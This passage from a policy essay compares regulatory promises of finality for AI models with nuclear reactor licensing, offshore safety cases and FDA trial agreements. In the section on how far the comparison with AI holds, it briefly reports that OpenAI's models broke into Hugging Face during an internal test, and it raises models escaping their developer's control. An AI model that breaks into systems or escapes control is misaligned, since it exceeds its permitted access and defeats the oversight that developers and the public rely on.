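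AI Frontiers proposes mandatory liability insurance instead. A developer would still choose and pay its insurer, but an insurer that underestimated the risk would lose its own money, whereas a certifier that made the same mistake would keep its fee. Suppose an insurer covers $1 billion of damage and thinks there is a 1% chance each year of having to pay it all. To break even, it charges a yearly premium of $10 million. If the true chance is 3%, it will pay out an average of $30 million a year and lose $20 million of that.

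Insurance also has limits. Insurers estimate risks from past losses, and there are hardly any for AI disasters. They also have no financial reason to worry about damage beyond the maximum they have agreed to pay. And they have a reason to check developers only if courts hold developers liable. Adopting SB 813's original defence would have removed much of that reason.

Fathom's general answer to doubts about private oversight is to combine public accountability with private technical expertise. It argues that a company cannot be trusted to assess itself, so the government should license independent experts who compete to do it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote a companion law to SB 813, also objected to companies grading their own homework, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Both arguments are good reasons to have an outside check,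 but neither is a reason to let the company choose who carries it out.

California's laws partly answer the objection. A verifier may charge market rates, but its payment cannot depend on the result. Under Bauer-Kahan's law, AI auditors will have to register from 2029. They may not assess their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the matter at the audited company within the previous 12 months. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but verifiers would still be under pressure to please a developer that could hire someone else the next year. California could remove that pressure by collecting a fee from developers and assigning the verifiers itself.

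### What a safe harbour promises

A regulator that promises not to withdraw an approval may have to leave a dangerous product in use. A safe harbour avoids this, because a state can take a model off the market and still protect the developer from claims over injuries that happened while it was certified. A safe harbour is also easier for developers to trust. Under the original SB 813, a judge would have asked only whether the model was certified on the day of the injury, and officials could not have changed that fact later. Lawmakers could repeal the protection, but American courts usually assume that a new law does not apply to past events unless it clearly says so.

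Taxpayers bear the cost when a government compensates a developer for withdrawing its product, whereas a complete defence leaves the losses with the people the model injured, including bystanders who never chose to use it. Henry and colleagues' model of testing and liability suggests that shielding a developer is worthwhile only when a good product brings large benefits to others. None of the state schemes has certifiers check for such benefits.

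A safe harbour also does little to reduce the greatest dangers. A company cannot pay out more than its assets and insurance cover, so the threat of lawsuits adds little deterrence against a disaster that would bankrupt it anyway. Protection from those lawsuits is therefore a weak reward for guarding against one.

Developers also risk losing their market, and none of these schemes would have prevented the US government from suspending Anthropic's models in 2026 or required anyone to compensate the company for lost sales. After a model loses its certificate, its developer can be sued over new injuries, including any that involve copies of published weights.

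State protection also stops at the state's borders. Someone injured by a certified model in Texas could sue there, and a Texas court would not have to follow California's rules on evidence. Even within Connecticut, a federal court would normally apply federal rules about which evidence to admit. An affirmative defence or a presumption would usually still apply when a federal court hears a claim under state law. The evidence rules that survived in California and Connecticut are therefore weak protection that is also less likely to apply outside state court. Congress could override the state schemes, as some federal bills would for outside verification. Courts have had to decide how far federal approval of medical products displaces state claims.

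A developer that sells nationwide might have to satisfy verifiers in several states. BSA, a software trade group, warned that SB 813 could cause California's standards to diverge from international ones. The law requires the agency to follow existing audit standards where practicable and to accept audits companies have already had done for similar purposes. Connecticut's evaluation must recommend legislation, where useful, for mutual recognition of verifications with other states. Mutual recognition would spare developers repeated audits, but each state's courts would still decide what legal effect a verification had under that state's law.

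## Nuclear reactors and offshore platforms

A safe harbour limits what courts can do to a developer but leaves the regulator free to change its mind. American nuclear regulators, however, have restricted their own power to reopen an approval. British regulators of offshore oil and gas platforms instead require operators to keep re-examining their safety cases, and precautions that satisfied the regulator five years ago may no longer be enough.

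### Licensing a reactor under Part 52

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used to license every reactor in two steps. A company got a construction permit for a preliminary design, built the plant, and then applied for a licence to operate it. By then it had spent heavily on construction, and opponents could contest the plant's safety in a new round of hearings. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion and closed without operating commercially, largely because the county refused to help plan an evacuation.

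The NRC created another licensing route in *Early Site Permits; Standard Design Certifications; and Combined Licenses* (1989). Under this route, usually called Part 52 after its place in the federal regulations, the NRC makes most of the decisions before construction. At a designer's request, it can certify a reactor design by issuing a regulation after public comment. A power company that wants to build the design then applies for a combined licence, which covers construction and operation. When the NRC decides on that licence, it cannot reopen questions it settled when it certified the design.

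The combined licence lists the inspections, tests and analyses that the company must carry out, with an acceptance criterion for each. For a tank of cooling water, for example, the company measures the finished tank, which must hold at least the stated volume. The company cannot load fuel until the NRC has found that the plant meets every criterion. Opponents can ask for a hearing at that point, but they have to show that the plant fails a criterion and that the failure matters for safety. They cannot argue at the hearing that the NRC should have set stricter criteria when it issued the licence.

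### When the NRC may reopen a design

The promise to leave a certified design alone is in section 52.63 of the regulations. In the version in force in July 2026, reproduced in eCFR's *Finality of standard design certifications*, the NRC can change a certified design only by issuing another regulation, again with public comment. It must also find that the change does one of seven things:

- brings the design or the plants using it into line with the regulations that applied when the NRC certified it;
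- is necessary for adequate protection of public health and safety or of national security;
- reduces an unnecessary burden while maintaining protection;
- supplies design details that the company will need for the final tests;
- corrects a material error;
- substantially increases overall safety, reliability or security, at a cost that the improvement justifies;
- makes plants that use the design more alike.

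Under the first ground, the NRC judges compliance by the rules in force when it certified the design, so a stricter rule adopted later does not make an old design unlawful. By contrast, developers who sign the EU's code of practice for AI often have to keep up with the state of the art.

The NRC can change the certified part of the design at a single plant by issuing an order instead of a new regulation, but it has fewer grounds for doing so. The change must be necessary for compliance with the original rules or for adequate protection, and the plant's circumstances must be special.

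An earlier version of section 52.63 allowed changes to a certified design on only the first two grounds. The NRC itself added the other five. Some of them help plant owners, but allowing changes for a substantial and affordable safety improvement weakened the original promise. Because section 52.63 is a regulation and not a statute or a contract, the NRC can rewrite it, as long as it follows the usual procedure and gives reasons that a court will accept.

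### The backfit rule

A separate rule covers everything else at a plant, including its operating procedures and the parts outside the certified design. The NRC calls a change it imposes after approval a backfit. eCFR's *Backfitting* defines the term to include changes that result from a new interpretation of an old rule. Without that provision, a regulator could raise its demands while claiming that the standard was the same.

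The NRC normally has to analyse a backfit in writing before imposing it. The analysis covers the change in risk to the public and to workers, the cost of installation and lost production, and whether the backfit would make the plant more complicated to run. The NRC can go ahead only if the backfit would substantially increase protection and the benefit justifies the cost.

The NRC needs no such analysis in three cases. The first is when a change is necessary to make the plant comply with its licence, the rules or the owner's written commitments. The second is when the change is necessary for adequate protection, in which case the NRC must require it whatever it costs. The third is when the NRC is defining or redefining how much protection counts as adequate. In each case it must still publish its reasons, although in an emergency it can act first and write them down afterwards.

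The last exception could be very large, because no law sets a numerical standard for adequate protection. If a majority of the commissioners decide that the old level was too low, the cost test no longer applies. The owner is then protected mainly because commissioners who want the change must persuade their colleagues, and perhaps judges, that it concerns a minimum level of safety and is not merely desirable.

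The NRC could hardly have promised much more. In 1987 a federal appeals court struck down the 1985 version of the rule because it seemed to let the agency weigh costs even when adequate protection was at stake, which the Atomic Energy Act did not allow. The NRC adopted the rule's present structure the following year. A regulator can bind itself only as far as its statute permits, so the owner of an approved plant could not have enforced in court a promise to ignore a serious danger there.

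The cost test does stop some changes. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, NRC staff recommended filters for the emergency vents on about 30 older American reactors, so that operators could relieve pressure in a damaged reactor while releasing less radioactive material. The filters would have cost around $15 million per reactor. Several European countries already required them, but the staff's own figures did not show that the benefits exceeded the cost, and the case for filters depended on benefits that were harder to measure. The commissioners required stronger vents in 2013 and decided against requiring filters in 2015. Whether that decision was sensible depends largely on how far one trusts estimates of the probability of a meltdown.

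In the terms of Ottaviani and Wickelgren's model, the NRC has promised a lenient standard. It will tolerate an approved plant that is somewhat less safe than one it would approve today, but not one below a minimum. The requirement for a written analysis makes this promise easier to check, because the NRC must state which ground it is using and why. An owner can then challenge those reasons. But the NRC doesn't compensate owners for backfits, even when it changes its mind about a danger it had already considered.

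### The rule changes of 2025 and 2026

As part of his effort to speed up reactor licensing, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 in May 2025. It required the NRC to revise all its regulations and to set "stringent thresholds" for demanding design changes once construction had begun. In July 2026, the wording of both rules was still unchanged. The NRC had last amended the backfit rule in 2024, and Section 52.63 still had its seven grounds.

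According to FR Tracker (2025), a rule that took effect on 15 September 2025 extended the duration of certifications from 15 years to 40. The list of grounds is the same, but the NRC has to rely on it for much longer before the designer must apply for renewal.

On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed, in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, to delete the last of the seven grounds, which lets it require a change to a certified design just to make plants more alike. This is a small concession, since the NRC could still require changes on the other six grounds, and those changes would normally apply to every plant that uses the design. The proposal's larger effect would be to let owners make many changes of their own without permission.

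Other parts of the package would also make approvals last longer. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that renewed operating licences could run for 40 years instead of 20. Approvals of sites for future reactors would no longer expire, but the NRC would treat information that goes out of date, such as population figures or earthquake estimates, as settled for only 20 years unless the holder updated it. This is a sensible limit because it ties the NRC's commitment to how long the evidence is likely to stay accurate.

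The public could comment until 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The president's order had set a November deadline for final rules, but NRC chairman Ho Nieh expected the commissioners to consider this one around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. A further proposal, made in September, would change licensing and oversight for both existing and new plants, according to gHale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026). In October, the NRC completed its first major reactor rule under the order. The rule lets applicants reuse test results from military and Energy Department reactors, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*.

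The durability of an approval depends heavily on politics. The NRC rewrote its rules in reactor owners' favour at the direction of a president who wanted more nuclear power, and a president who wanted less could try to have the rules changed against them.

### Vogtle units 3 and 4

Only two reactors have reached commercial operation under a combined licence, units 3 and 4 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. They use the AP1000, a design by the American company Westinghouse that relies on gravity and natural circulation to cool the reactor in an emergency.

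The commissioners voted 4–1 for the licences on 9 February 2012, eleven months after Fukushima. An NRC task force had recommended a series of safety improvements, but the NRC had not yet required any of them. Chairman Gregory Jaczko voted against, objecting in *Chairman Gregory B. Jaczko, Dissenting* that there was no binding obligation to apply the lessons of Fukushima before the reactors operated. He wanted the licence to include that obligation as a condition.

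The other four commissioners thought Jaczko's condition unnecessary because the NRC could impose new requirements later without writing them into the licence, as The Christian Science Monitor reported. Commissioner Kristine Svinicki replied for them that nobody at the NRC had forgotten Fukushima, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC issues licenses for Southern's Vogtle project*. The disagreement was about who should bear the risk of the NRC changing its mind. Under Jaczko's condition, the owner would have accepted an open-ended obligation in advance, whereas the NRC would otherwise have to justify each new requirement under its finality rules.

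The majority proved right about the NRC's powers, at least in the short run. On 12 March 2012, a month after it issued the licences, the NRC ordered changes at American reactors, and two of the orders covered the new Vogtle units. One required equipment and plans to keep the reactor and the spent fuel cool if an extreme event cut off power for a long time, which the NRC justified as necessary for adequate protection. The other required reliable instruments to show the water level in the pools that hold spent fuel. For this order, the commissioners cited the extraordinary circumstances rather than adequate protection, and exempted it from both the backfit rule and section 52.63. The owner had to comply with both orders before loading fuel.

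The instruments cost little compared with the plant, and few people would call the requirement unreasonable. Still, the NRC set aside its promise of finality within five weeks of issuing the first licences that relied on it. If a regulator can suspend such a promise whenever it finds the circumstances extraordinary, the promise offers the least protection after an accident, when public pressure on the regulator is strongest.

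Jaczko also had a point about the longer run. In January 2019 the commissioners voted 3–2 for a final rule based on the lessons of Fukushima. They removed the staff's proposed requirement that plants' emergency equipment withstand the larger floods and earthquakes predicted by newer studies. The majority preferred to decide this plant by plant under the backfit rule.

The final check of unit 3 went smoothly. Its licence contained 398 acceptance criteria by the end, after Southern Nuclear, the plant's operator, got permission to combine some of them. Southern reported on 29 July 2022 that it had met them all, and the NRC issued its finding on 3 August. Southern loaded the fuel in October. There was no second round of hearings on the design of the kind owners had feared under the old system.

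Little else about the project went smoothly. When the NRC approved the licences, the reactors were due to start as early as 2016 and 2017, according to the Associated Press (2012), but they entered commercial operation in July 2023 and April 2024. The cost rose from about $14 billion to about $35 billion. Westinghouse had not finished the detailed design when construction began, suppliers delivered faulty components, and workers had to redo much of the electrical installation. Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy in March 2017. A few months later, the owners of two AP1000 reactors in South Carolina, which had the same kind of licence, abandoned them after spending about $9 billion.

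Finality did not prevent delay or high costs at Vogtle. It addressed the risk that the regulator would reopen the design of a nearly finished plant, but most of the trouble came from other risks. It may have prevented some further delay, but nobody can say how much, because no similar plant from the same period went through the old process.

Finality also caused some delay. The NRC promises not to change a certified design, but the builder may not freely change it either. In 2012 workers installed steel reinforcement for unit 3's foundation that didn't match the certified design, and Southern could not pour the concrete until the NRC amended the licence the following year. The NRC counts nearly 200 licence amendments during construction. Southern sometimes needed one for a change that didn't affect safety, such as an edit to a bibliography, because the certification required approval for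 changes to any part of the document. The NRC never refused an exemption solely because it would make the plant less like others of its design. A very detailed approval is easy to hold the regulator to, but it also means the builder needs legal approval for every improvement.

The NRC's promise also did not bind the state officials who set electricity prices and decided how much of the cost Georgia Power, the main owner, could recover. In December 2023 they let it charge customers for about $7.6 billion of construction and related costs, and the company absorbed about $2.6 billion. Even if a safety regulator leaves an approved design alone, the investor can lose money because of another regulator's decision, much as American power companies did in the 1980s.

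### Piper Alpha and the offshore safety case

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, off Scotland, where an explosion and fire killed 167 people on 6 July 1988. That day, maintenance workers had removed a safety valve from a pump and covered the opening with a metal plate. The night shift did not know the valve was missing, because its paperwork was not with the pump's. When the other pump failed, they started the one without the valve, and gas leaked and exploded. The platform's internal walls could resist fire but not an explosion, and the crew had switched the pumps for fire-fighting water to manual control to protect divers. Two neighbouring platforms kept sending oil towards Piper Alpha, which fed the fire.

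A public inquiry under the Scottish judge Lord Cullen reported in November 1990. The government's inspectors had visited the platform shortly before the disaster but had not noticed how badly the work permit system functioned. The Department of Energy was then responsible for offshore safety and also promoted oil production. The rules mostly set detailed requirements for particular equipment, and an operator could satisfy them without considering how a fire in one part of the platform might spread to the rest.

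Lord Cullen made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. It moved responsibility for offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, and from 1993 it required a safety case for every installation. Operators of existing platforms had until November 1995 to get theirs accepted. The current regulations date from 2015. The regulator is now a partnership between the Health and Safety Executive and the government's offshore environmental regulator.

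An operator may not run a platform until the regulator has accepted its safety case, so this is approval regulation. The operator has to show that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident and reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. In British law, this means the operator must take a precaution unless the money and trouble it requires would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The regulator publishes the principles its assessors use, which describe a good argument but set few figures. Operators pay for the assessment by the hour.

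Officials deliberately speak of "accepting" a safety case. Acceptance means that the operator's approach to managing risk appears sound. The operator remains responsible for safety and can't defend itself after an accident by pointing out that the regulator had reviewed the safety case.

### The duty to look again

The operator of a British offshore platform must revise its safety case whenever appropriate, and the regulator must accept any material change before the operator puts it into effect. The operator must also thoroughly review the whole case at least every five years, or sooner if the regulator tells it to. In that review, the operator checks whether the original argument still holds now that the platform is older, the equipment has changed and engineers know more.

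The 1992 regulations were stricter in one respect, because they required operators to resubmit their whole safety case every three years. In 2005 the government replaced this with the five-year review, which the operator carries out itself. Resubmission had produced a lot of paperwork, and officials wanted to spend more time inspecting platforms. The change made the regime cheaper to run but put more trust in the operator, whose staff are the least likely to question assumptions they have worked with for years.

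The regulator can direct an operator to revise an accepted case, and can suspend the case if the operator does not deal with the problem. Without a current case, the platform cannot lawfully operate. If an inspector finds a risk of serious injury, they can issue a prohibition notice to stop the dangerous activity at once. The inspector doesn't have to show that the regulator was wrong to accept the case or that a precaution has only recently become affordable, and the operator receives no compensation.

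British operators have no promise that an approval is final, but they can get a tribunal to decide whether the regulator had its facts right. In 2013 an inspector issued a notice banning the use of stairways to the helicopter deck on a Chevron platform because they looked badly corroded. Chevron sent the metal for testing, and nearly all of it proved strong enough. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court held that a tribunal could take such later evidence into account and cancel the notice.

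Lack of finality does not seem to have driven oil companies away. British oil production rose through most of the 1990s, as the new regime came into force, and peaked in 1999. Many fields were profitable enough to develop under stricter rules, and companies had already spent much of the money on existing platforms. Reactors usually have thinner margins and take longer to repay their cost. This fits Ottaviani and Wickelgren's finding that a promise matters only when a firm is close to staying out.

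Britain and the United States also regulate reactors differently. Britain requires reactor operators to carry out a major safety review every ten years, while the NRC relies on continuous inspection and the backfit rule. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop the principle that companies must keep radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", and to rely more on fixed numerical limits. According to Power Magazine, officials thought the old principle led to open-ended and subjective expectations at very low doses. The British standard has a similar weakness, though its supporters regard the open-endedness as its main strength, because an operator always has to ask what more it could reasonably do.

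### Whether safety cases work

Britain has not had another offshore disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since 1995, when the last of the existing platforms had their safety cases accepted. This is encouraging but weak evidence that safety cases work. If there would have been one such disaster every 25 years on average without the reform, there would still have been about a 29% chance of none in the 31 years to 2026. Britain also made other changes after Piper Alpha, including to the regulator, the valves on undersea pipelines and how crews plan evacuations, so even a clear improvement would not show that safety cases were responsible.

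Smaller failures happen often enough to be more informative. Between 2004 and 2007, the Health and Safety Executive inspected the maintenance of nearly 100 offshore installations. Many were in poor physical condition, and on some, safety-critical equipment did not work properly. Every installation needed an accepted safety case to operate, but managers had let the maintenance systems described in those safety cases run down while oil prices were low.

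Critics doubt that the method would be an improvement elsewhere. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that hardly anyone had tested whether safety cases reduce accidents. She also thought that asking engineers to argue that a system is safe encourages them to look for evidence that it is. She wanted them to look for ways it could be unsafe instead. Also in 2011, the American legal scholar Rena Steinzor opposed importing the British regime after the Deepwater Horizon disaster killed 11 workers in the Gulf of Mexico. She thought the regime depended on confidential negotiation between companies and a well-staffed regulator, and that American agencies were too weak for the task.

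The best-documented failure happened in military aviation. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people aboard. Fuel had most likely escaped and reached a very hot pipe in a compartment with no fire protection. The pipe and the refuelling system had been dangerously close together for years.

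BAE Systems, the company responsible for the Nimrod's design, prepared the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005 for the Ministry of Defence team that managed the fleet. Another company, QinetiQ, acted as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that all three had failed. BAE had left more than 40% of the hazards open and over 30% unclassified, and had not made this clear to the team when it presented the work as complete. QinetiQ had supported the result without checking it properly, and the ministry's team had not examined it critically.

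According to Haddon-Cave, the underlying problem was that nearly everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for over 30 years. They treated the safety case as documentation of a known fact. He concluded that a competent safety case would have revealed the danger and prevented the accident, so he recommended keeping the method but making the documents shorter and having people who know and operate the aircraft write them. He also proposed calling them "risk cases" so that the people writing them would not start by assuming the aircraft was safe. The government also set up a separate military aviation regulator in 2010.

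Nimrod is stronger evidence about how safety cases are reviewed than about safety cases themselves. Three organisations were formally involved, but the one that wrote the safety case wanted to finish the job, the adviser wanted to keep its customer, and the customer wanted to keep its aircraft flying. None of them had much to gain from finding a fault. The offshore regulator at least does not own the platforms, and it can refuse a case without losing business.

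### How far the comparison with AI holds

Both regimes put the decisive check before the main danger exists. A reactor cannot melt down without fuel, so the check comes before fuel is loaded, and an offshore operator needs an accepted safety case before it starts production. For AI, the danger may begin before deployment. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so a regulator that copied Part 52 would want some of its criteria met before a developer gave a new model tools and let it act.

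Much of the backfit rule could also apply to AI. A regulator that wanted a new safeguard on an approved model would have to explain in writing how much risk the safeguard would remove and what it would cost, unless the model fell below a minimum level of safety. In an emergency, the regulator could act first and publish its reasons later. Under such a rule, the Commerce Department could have suspended Anthropic's models just as quickly in June 2026, but it would then have had to explain why the jailbreak was serious enough to justify the suspension. Adding a safeguard is usually far cheaper for a model that runs on its developer's servers than for a reactor, because the developer can update every copy at once. AI developers therefore need less protection than reactor owners from reasonable demands for improvement, but they need as much protection from being shut down without reasons.

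AI companies could easily acquire the habit that the Nimrod inquiry identified. If several generations of models have caused no disaster, a developer's staff may assume that the next one is safe too and write the safety case to match. That assumption would be even weaker than it was for the Nimrod, because the aircraft stayed much the same for long periods, whereas each new AI model may be able to do things that the previous one could not.

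The nuclear timetable is too slow for AI. The NRC can treat a reactor design as settled for 40 years because the physics does not change and the design hardly does. A British-style five-year review would come after most frontier models had been replaced. The EU's code, with updates at least every six months for the most capable models, is a better fit. Reviews after specified events, such as the discovery of a new way to defeat safeguards, would be better still.

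But the same pace also means that a promise burdens the public less. A reactor owner needs decades of protection to recover its investment. A frontier model earns much of its revenue within months, so a regulator could give its developer valuable protection by promising not to add requirements for, say, a year, except to address serious dangers. The proposed American rule on reactor sites, under which facts that go out of date stay settled for a limited time, could serve as a model, though the period for AI would be much shorter than 20 years.

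Operating experience is the hardest thing for AI regulators to replace. The world's commercial reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. A common target, one case of serious core damage per 10,000 reactor-years, implies about two cases so far. There have been at least five: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. Those cases are few, and the reactors differed greatly in design, but they are enough to make regulators doubt optimistic calculations. No comparable record exists for catastrophic harm from AI. Regulators can learn from billions of chatbot conversations how often a model gives bad medical advice, but very little about how often a more capable successor would escape its developer's control.

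NRC engineers and British offshore inspectors have also spent careers learning which claims in an application to doubt, and the British regulator can compare one operator's case with dozens of others for similar platforms. An AI regulator would start with a few developers, whose models change every few months, and with hardly any examples of safety cases that later proved right or wrong. It would probably make more mistakes in its first approvals than the NRC makes now, so it would have more reason to keep the power to correct them.

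## Medicines and medical devices

Since 1997, American law has let a drug company and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) agree on a trial's design before the trial starts. This is the closest existing equivalent of a binding commitment about acceptance criteria. Drug companies need assurance this early because they may spend years and hundreds of millions of dollars on a trial before the FDA decides whether the results are good enough. The finality rules for American reactors, by contrast, protect a design after the regulator has approved it.

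### Agreeing on the evidence in advance

The FDA calls such an agreement a special protocol assessment. Under the U.S. Code (2020), the FDA must meet any company that makes a reasonable written request to discuss the design and size of the trials meant to show that a drug works. If the two sides agree, the FDA puts the terms in writing. Once testing has begun, it can change them only if the company consents in writing, or if the director of the division reviewing the drug finds that a "substantial scientific issue" has come to light since then and is "essential" to judging whether the drug is safe or works. The director must give the decision in writing and offer the company a meeting to document the issue.

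The FDA's guidance *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018) describes agreements with companies on the critical parts of a trial, such as which patients can enter, what dose they take, which outcomes count and how the company will analyse them. After agreeing to a 12-week trial, the FDA can't normally object that it should have lasted a year. But it doesn't promise to approve the drug, even if the company runs the trial as agreed. It still reviews the whole application, including any side effects, and can find the evidence inadequate. The company also loses its protection if it makes a substantial change to the trial without the FDA's agreement.

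How firmly the promise binds the FDA depends on what counts as a substantial scientific issue. The guidance gives four examples: data that cast doubt on the agreed outcome measure, new safety concerns about the drug or its class, a major shift in how doctors diagnose or treat the disease, and false or incomplete information from the company. The list is open-ended, and the FDA says it may also change its mind after re-evaluating existing knowledge. The statute requires only that someone identify the issue after testing begins, so a new interpretation of old evidence might be enough.

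The FDA first described these situations in a 2016 draft, according to the Pink Sheet's *US FDA Special Protocol Assessment Draft Guidance Adds Biosimilars But Not Much*. The industry association BIO (2016) asked the FDA to explain both "substantial scientific issue" and "essential" more fully, because companies could not otherwise judge whether an agreement was worth seeking. Congress made a weaker version of the promise for breakthrough medical devices. Under the U.S. Code, the FDA can depart from an agreed trial for these devices if a substantial scientific issue merely "exists", even if everyone could have known about it at the start.

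The FDA's drug centre made more than 1,000 agreements between 1997 and 2016 and rescinded less than 1% of them. That rate somewhat overstates how reliable the agreements are, because it includes agreements whose trials failed. After a failed trial, the company has no more use for the agreement and the FDA has no reason to rescind it. A more useful figure for a company deciding whether to invest is how often the FDA stands by its agreement when the trial succeeds.

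### Amarin's ANCHOR trial

The small drug company Amarin makes Vascepa, a purified omega-3 fatty acid from fish oil that lowers triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. In July 2012 the FDA approved it for people with very high triglycerides, who are at risk of an inflamed pancreas. Amarin also wanted to sell it to people who took statins, the standard cholesterol drugs, but still had moderately high triglycerides. Their main risk was heart disease.

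On 6 July 2009 Amarin and the FDA had agreed on a trial, called ANCHOR, for this second group. It would mainly measure the change in triglycerides over 12 weeks, but would also track other blood markers, such as cholesterol. Lower triglycerides were a surrogate endpoint, standing in for fewer heart attacks. The FDA also wanted direct evidence, so it required Amarin to begin a much larger trial, REDUCE-IT, and enrol at least half its patients before applying for approval using ANCHOR. Amarin said this condition cost it more than $100 million and caused a delay of over 16 months, according to *Amarin Pharma, Inc. et al v. United States Food & Drug Administration* (Engelmayer, 2015), a federal judge's decision in a later lawsuit.

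ANCHOR met every target. Triglycerides fell by 21.5% relative to the placebo, and Amarin applied for approval in February 2013.

Meanwhile, three trials of other drugs had weakened the case for using triglycerides as a surrogate. *Declaration of Curtis Rosebraugh* (Rosebraugh, 2015), the sworn account of the FDA official whose office oversaw the review, describes them. ACCORD-Lipid, published in March 2010, added a fenofibrate to a statin. AIM-HIGH, published in December 2011, added niacin in 3,414 patients, and researchers stopped the trial early because the niacin was not working. HPS2-THRIVE also tested niacin, in 25,673 patients, and its results came out in March 2013, about two weeks after Amarin applied. All three treatments lowered triglycerides, but none significantly reduced heart attacks and similar events.

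On 16 October 2013 the FDA's outside advisers voted 9–2 against approving the new use before REDUCE-IT finished. On 29 October the FDA rescinded the ANCHOR agreement. BioCentury's *FDA says Amarin's ANCHOR endpoint no longer sufficient* (2013) reported that Amarin's shares fell 15% in after-hours trading. BioCentury's *FDA declines to reinstate Vascepa SPA* (2014) reported that they fell another 24% in January 2014, when the reviewing division refused to reinstate the agreement. Amarin lost two further appeals within the FDA, which formally refused to approve the new use in April 2015.

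Amarin then sued, but on free-speech grounds. Doctors may legally prescribe an approved drug for other purposes, and more than half of Vascepa prescriptions in the year to March 2014 were for the group that ANCHOR had studied, but the FDA had warned that it might treat marketing for that use as illegal. In August 2015 Engelmayer ruled that Amarin could tell doctors about the use as long as what it said was truthful and not misleading. The two sides told the court in March 2016 that they had settled, as a letter in *Amarin Pharma, Inc., et al. v. United States Food & Drug Admin* (2016) records, but Amarin had not got its agreement back.

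REDUCE-IT's results came out in November 2018. The trial followed 8,179 patients for a median of 4.9 years. A heart attack, stroke, death from heart disease or a related event occurred in 17.2% of those taking Vascepa and 22.0% of those taking the placebo, a relative reduction of about 25%. In December 2019 the FDA approved Vascepa to reduce these risks in certain patients, six years after it rescinded the ANCHOR agreement.

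### A broken promise or a proper exception

Amarin had a strong complaint. It had run the trial and got the results that the FDA asked for. None of the new evidence concerned Vascepa, and Amarin argued that fenofibrates and niacin work differently in the body. The FDA had also amended its agreement with Amarin in May 2010, two months after the ACCORD-Lipid results, and kept triglycerides as the measure. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Revises Guidance on Special Protocol Assessments, Attempts to Reduce Uncertainty* argues that each rescission makes these agreements less valuable, especially when the trial is complete or nearly complete, because the company has already spent the money.

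Engelmayer went further in his opinion and wrote that the FDA was obliged to approve a drug that met the agreed benchmarks. That statement was background in a case about speech, and neither the statute nor the FDA's guidance supports it.

The FDA used the exception much as Congress wrote it. The three trials were large and run by others, and their results appeared after the 2009 agreement. The FDA put its reasons in writing, consulted outside experts and heard several appeals. It also applied the same reasoning to Amarin's competitors in April 2015, when it withdrew approval for using two drugs, Trilipix and Niaspan, with statins.

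But those competitors kept their approvals for 18 months after Amarin lost its agreement. In 2011, only four of 13 FDA advisers had voted to end Trilipix's use with statins because of ACCORD-Lipid, and the FDA decided to change the label and wait for more evidence. A company with an approval was therefore better protected than one with only a promise about how to get one.

Amarin appears to have been right that Vascepa works, but the REDUCE-IT result doesn't show that the FDA was wrong to rescind the agreement. Patients benefited about equally whether or not their triglycerides fell to normal levels, so the drug probably helped mainly in some other way, and the FDA appears to have been right to doubt triglycerides as a measure of benefit. In an earlier Japanese trial, a similar omega-3 drug cut major coronary events by 19%, although triglycerides were only about 5% lower. The FDA had discounted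 that trial partly because patients and doctors knew who was taking the drug. In 2020 another large trial found that a different omega-3 product lowered triglycerides without preventing heart disease. Some critics also suspect that the mineral oil in REDUCE-IT's placebo harmed patients slightly and made Vascepa look better than it was.

The exception was therefore justified, but it left the company to pay for a mistake both sides had made. The FDA could have refused approval and still reimbursed some of the cost of ANCHOR, but Congress provided no such payment. Ottaviani and Wickelgren recommend similar compensation for a firm after a reversal.

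An AI regulator could make a similar promise about the tests in a safety case. AI tests usually take weeks or months rather than years, so new evidence would have less time to undermine the agreement before the regulator decided. The regulator would still need an exception, for instance if researchers found that models with high scores on the agreed test were no harder to misuse. The FDA decided all of Amarin's appeals itself, so an AI developer might trust the promise more if an outside panel decided whether a new issue was serious enough to use the exception.

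### Approving changes before a company makes them

An approved medicine usually stays chemically the same, but software changes often. If a company had to apply again for every significant improvement to an AI-enabled device, it might leave known faults in place. In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The company can then make the planned changes without another application, as long as it follows the plan.

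The current guidance for AI-enabled devices, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review. It recommends a plan with three parts, which the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the previous version, explains in more detail:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the company intends to make and how the device should perform afterwards.
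- The modification protocol explains how the company will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release the update. It includes acceptance criteria for each change.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the company will limit the risks.

Suppose a company sells software that examines photographs of skin and tells dermatologists which marks may be cancerous. Its plan allows it to retrain the software on new photographs. Before releasing an update, the company must test it on 2,000 photographs from hospitals that supplied none of the training data. The update must detect at least 90% of cancers and clear at least 70% of harmless marks. Its detection rate must not fall by more than two percentage points for any group of skin tones.

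An update that detects 93% of cancers, clears 74% of harmless marks and passes the check on skin tones can be released immediately. One that detects 95% but clears only 66% can't, because too many healthy people would have biopsies. The company needs a new authorisation to sell the software directly to patients, since the plan covers only use by dermatologists.

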